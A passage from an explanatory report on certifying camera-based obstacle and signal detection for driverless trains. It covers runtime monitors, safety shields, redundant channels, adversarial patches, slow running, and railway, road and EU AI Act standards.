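| Medium | 5,944 / 0 | 22,728 / 20,460 | 52% / 47% |

The monitor removed almost every false detection and took only about 0.7 milliseconds per check. Removing false detections matters most for Sh1, the "track free" signal, because detecting it falsely could send a train into danger. However, the monitor also rejected thousands of correct detections, and it cannot find signs that the detector missed.

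Roßbach and Leuschel made the test images by pasting randomly altered signs onto views from driver's cabs, so the results may not hold for real signs or deliberate attacks. To cause a false Sh1 detection, an attacker would have to produce the right outlines as well as mislead the network. This requirement rules out most faint pixel changes, but not a painted copy of the sign.

A monitor that rejected a real stop sign would be worse than no monitor. *Using Formal Models, Safety Shields and Certified Control* (2024) examines two remedies in a simulated train whose monitor is called certified control. One is to exempt stop signals from the monitor's check. The other is a safety shield, which stops the train if it detects no signal where it expects one. Without certified control or the shield, the train always stopped early at a falsely detected stop signal and made no progress. Certified control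 rejected every false detection in this simple environment, but it also rejected many correct ones. Combining it with the shield gave worse results than the shield alone, so designers need to test their safeguards together.

### Redundant channels and other sensors

Gleirscher and colleagues calculated how much redundancy could reduce missed obstacles. In their design, a train has three modules. Each module has one channel that uses a neural network and one that uses conventional image processing, and it reports an obstacle if either channel detects one. The train brakes unless all three modules report a clear track.

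They assume that each channel misses 4% of obstacles, and note that published results do not support a figure below 2%. They also assume that an obstacle or a degraded picture occurs twice a day. If all the channels fail independently:

One module: 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.0016

All three modules: 0.0016³ ≈ 4.1 × 10⁻⁹

Hazard rate: 4.1 × 10⁻⁹ × 2/24 ≈ 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour

This is almost 300 times better than the target. But if a single cause defeated all six channels in one of every 100,000 such events, it would add about 8 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, eight times the target. The result therefore depends far more on whether the channels fail independently than on the 4%.

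Gleirscher and colleagues recognise fog, snow and sandstorms as shared causes of failure, and expect at least one channel to detect the degraded picture and stop the train. An adversarial patch leaves the rest of the picture sharp, so there is no such degradation to detect, and a patch computed on one network may also fool another. Conventional image processing may therefore be a better second channel than another neural network, although an attacker could target it too.

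One proposal is to test the channels' independence by comparing which pixels each channel relied on. This can reveal strong dependence, but it cannot rule out a shared failure that occurs once in 100,000 events. The same proposal includes searching the network for adversarial examples before the main statistical tests, since failures found late would mean retraining and testing again. Adversarial training could reduce the number of such failures, but it would not make the channels independent.

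Radar and lidar avoid some causes of failure that cameras share, because ink on a poster does not change the distance they measure. They cannot read the colour of a signal, so a radio message, such as ETCS provides, would be a useful second source for signals. *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains* (Thomas and Conrad, 2025) also lists maps, satellite positioning and distance measurements from the train as ways to check whether a detection is plausible.

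More channels can also cause more false alarms. If each of six channels independently reported a false obstacle on 1% of occasions, the train would brake unnecessarily on about 6% of them. Thomas and Conrad list avoiding unjustified emergency braking among the usual safety goals.

### Slowing down

If the cameras can see only a short distance, the train can run slowly enough to stop within it. If reaction time is ignored, the highest safe speed is √(2 × a × d), where a is the deceleration and d is the detection range. At a deceleration of 0.7 m/s², that is about 60 km/h for a range of 200 metres and about 43 km/h for 100 metres.

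*A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Peleska, Brüning and colleagues, 2023) describes a train that slows down when it detects an obstacle or loses precise position data, and speeds up again when the problem has passed. Fixed rules control these reactions and only the perception system uses AI, so engineers can certify most of the train's control system by conventional methods.

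Peleska and colleagues consider the design certifiable for freight trains and metros, but not for driverless high-speed passenger trains. They limit the design to 120 km/h because they found no reliable failure probabilities for camera-based detection at higher speeds. Even 120 km/h is demanding for a camera, because a train braking at 0.7 m/s² needs about 790 metres to stop, and a person at that distance would be only three pixels wide in the illustrative camera.

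Slow running works only if the train can detect that its camera's view is poor. Fog is relatively easy to detect, but a patch that hides one person may leave no sign of a problem. An operator could instead run every train slowly where people often enter the track, but journeys would take longer.

### Railway standards

EN 50126 and EN 50129 are the main European standards for this kind of safety case, the documented argument that a system is safe enough. EN 50129 covers safety-related electronic systems for signalling. EN 50126 covers the process from hazards to safety requirements, and its second part includes methods for setting safety integrity levels (SILs), according to the Estonian standards body EVS (2017). The levels run from SIL 1 to SIL 4, the strictest. The target of 10⁻⁷ per hour used above belongs to SIL 3, while SIL 4 corresponds to 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ per hour.

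The numerical targets do not apply straightforwardly to a neural network. Short explains in *Does SIL Live up to Expectations?* that EN 50126 counts only random failures, such as a worn-out component, towards the numerical target. Developers control systematic failures, such as design errors, through the quality of the development process. A network's mistake is systematic, because the same picture and weights produce the same wrong answer every time. Gleirscher and colleagues add that EN 50129 accepts redundancy only as protection against random hardware faults. Their six-channel calculation therefore cannot support certification under EN 50129 alone, so they turn to ANSI/UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products that allows for errors from imperfect training.

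Short also estimated that conventional SIL 4 signalling systems had run for 710 million equipment hours without causing an accident. Counting one accident to be cautious, he put the accident rate at no more than 1.4 × 10⁻⁹ per hour. The 95% rule used earlier would give 4.2 × 10⁻⁹. Unsafe failures that cause no accident may be more frequent and often go unreported. A comparable operating record would be hard to build up for a recognition network, because each retraining changes the system under test.

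A new edition of EN 50129 is due to replace the 2018 edition. The catalogue entry for CENELEC's *EN 50129:2026* (2026) gives 14 May 2026 as the publication date but still lists the status as "Not Published". The draft proposes up to 36 months for withdrawing conflicting national standards, so the change would be gradual. Its table of contents includes guidance on programmable chips but no section on machine learning.

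The railway software standard EN 50716 mentions AI, but Zeller and Schnitzer (2025), in *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems*, report that it describes the difficulties only in general terms, in an annex. The German research project safe.trAIn concluded in a 2025 keynote that the standards contain no generally accepted method for showing that AI meets a SIL.

Even the safety target is unsettled. According to Thomas and Conrad, one detailed analysis assigns automated driving functions SIL 1 to, in exceptional cases, SIL 3, while safe.trAIn considers a 1% chance of failure per encounter appropriate. With one obstacle per 1,000 hours, that would allow 10⁻⁵ dangerous misses per hour, 100 times the freight-train target. Demonstrating the 1% rate at 95% confidence would take about 300 encounters without a miss, compared with 30,000 for the freight-train target.

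Human drivers are not an easy benchmark either. Thomas and Conrad cite an assumed human error rate of 10⁻³ per hour, but they also cite recent studies in which drivers could avoid only 30% of collisions with obstacles, even in good visibility. A train often cannot stop in time after its driver sees an obstacle.

### Road standards and the EU AI Act

ISO 21448 covers the safety of the intended functionality, which concerns harm that a vehicle can cause without any component breaking, for instance because its camera system cannot interpret a scene correctly. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adds guidance on AI in road vehicles. Under this document, developers have to build a safety argument from evidence about the design, the data, a safety analysis and tests. Zeller and Schnitzer point out that the document does not specify the safety requirements that the AI has to meet, so developers must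 justify any threshold for robust accuracy.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, is more explicit about attacks. It requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, including, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning and adversarial examples. The article also mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve robustness.

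However, Article 15 does not apply directly to trains and road vehicles. They come under separate product laws listed in Section B of the Act's Annex I, including the rail interoperability directive and the type-approval rules for motor vehicles. The European Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it adopts relevant new rules under those laws. The duties for a train's obstacle detector would therefore come from railway legislation.

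None of these standards or laws prescribes adversarial training. A developer can use it to improve a model, but the safety case needs evidence that the complete system is robust enough for its task, however the developer achieved it. Zeller and Schnitzer describe how safe.trAIn organised such evidence for a driverless regional train. The project listed 22 concerns about AI, including a lack of robustness, and assigned tests and other measures to them. Robustness tests can address that one concern, but experts still have to choose the pass mark, because the effect of a test score on the whole train's safety is often unclear.

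The project did not demonstrate a sufficient solution to four other concerns: the gap between synthetic and real pictures, unreliable results in rare situations, the model's uncertainty, and changes in the data during operation. High robust accuracy would not resolve any of them.
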